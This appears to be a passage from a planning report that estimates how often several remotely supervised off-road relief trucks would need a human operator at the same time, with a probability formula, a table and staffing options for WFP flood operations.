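Suppose two trucks each need a person for 12 minutes of a two-hour crossing, or ten percent of the time. If the needs arise independently, both trucks will need help at the same time for an average of one percent of the crossing (0.1 × 0.1), or 72 seconds.

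The overlaps are short but happen on most crossings. Suppose each truck's 12 minutes consist of six two-minute requests at random times. A request from the second truck overlaps one from the first if it starts within two minutes of it, before or after. A request from the second truck would therefore cause an overlap if it started in any of up to 24 of the 120 minutes, or 20 percent. The chance that all six of its requests avoid an overlap is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, so about three crossings in four include at least one.

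For n trucks that each need help for a share p of the time, the share of time in which two or more need it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Trucks per operator | Each needs help 10% of the time | Each needs help 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 26% |
| 6 | 11% | 47% |

The right-hand column is closer to what current off-road software would need. At the intervention rate of the best version that Triest and colleagues tested, a 20 km leg would need about 14 interventions. If each took two minutes, they would take up 23 percent of a two-hour crossing.

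The formula is also too optimistic, because trucks often need help for the same reason. One storm can soften the tracks under two trucks and weaken both radio links, just as one power cut caused hundreds of robotaxis to request help in the same evening. Two trucks on the same route will also reach the same river, but planners can stagger their arrivals by sending the second truck later.

If two trucks need the operator at once on firm, empty ground, little harm is done, since the second truck waits only a minute or two. But a waiting truck could drift in a river or draw a crowd near a village. A crowd around one truck might also occupy the operator for an hour. One operator could therefore look after two trucks only if one stays parked on firm ground whenever the other is in water or near people. A second operator should be close enough to take over within minutes. With a third to relieve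 them, two trucks would need three operators instead of four. This saving is modest, and WFP should not attempt it until it has used a single truck to measure how often the operator has to help.

Auto24's *Європа на порозі нового покоління роботизації військової логістики* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian motoring site, says that the German army is working on convoys in which one driver leads a column of heavy trucks with nobody in the others, and wants them from 2027. WFP could do the same in a flood, with one driven SHERP leading three unoccupied ones and the convoy carrying four to eight tonnes. The driver could see the ground, talk to people and look under the wheels. The driver would also face every danger on the route, so the convoy would suit a flooded district at peace but not a road with mines or ambushes, where the purpose of removing the operator is to keep people out of danger.
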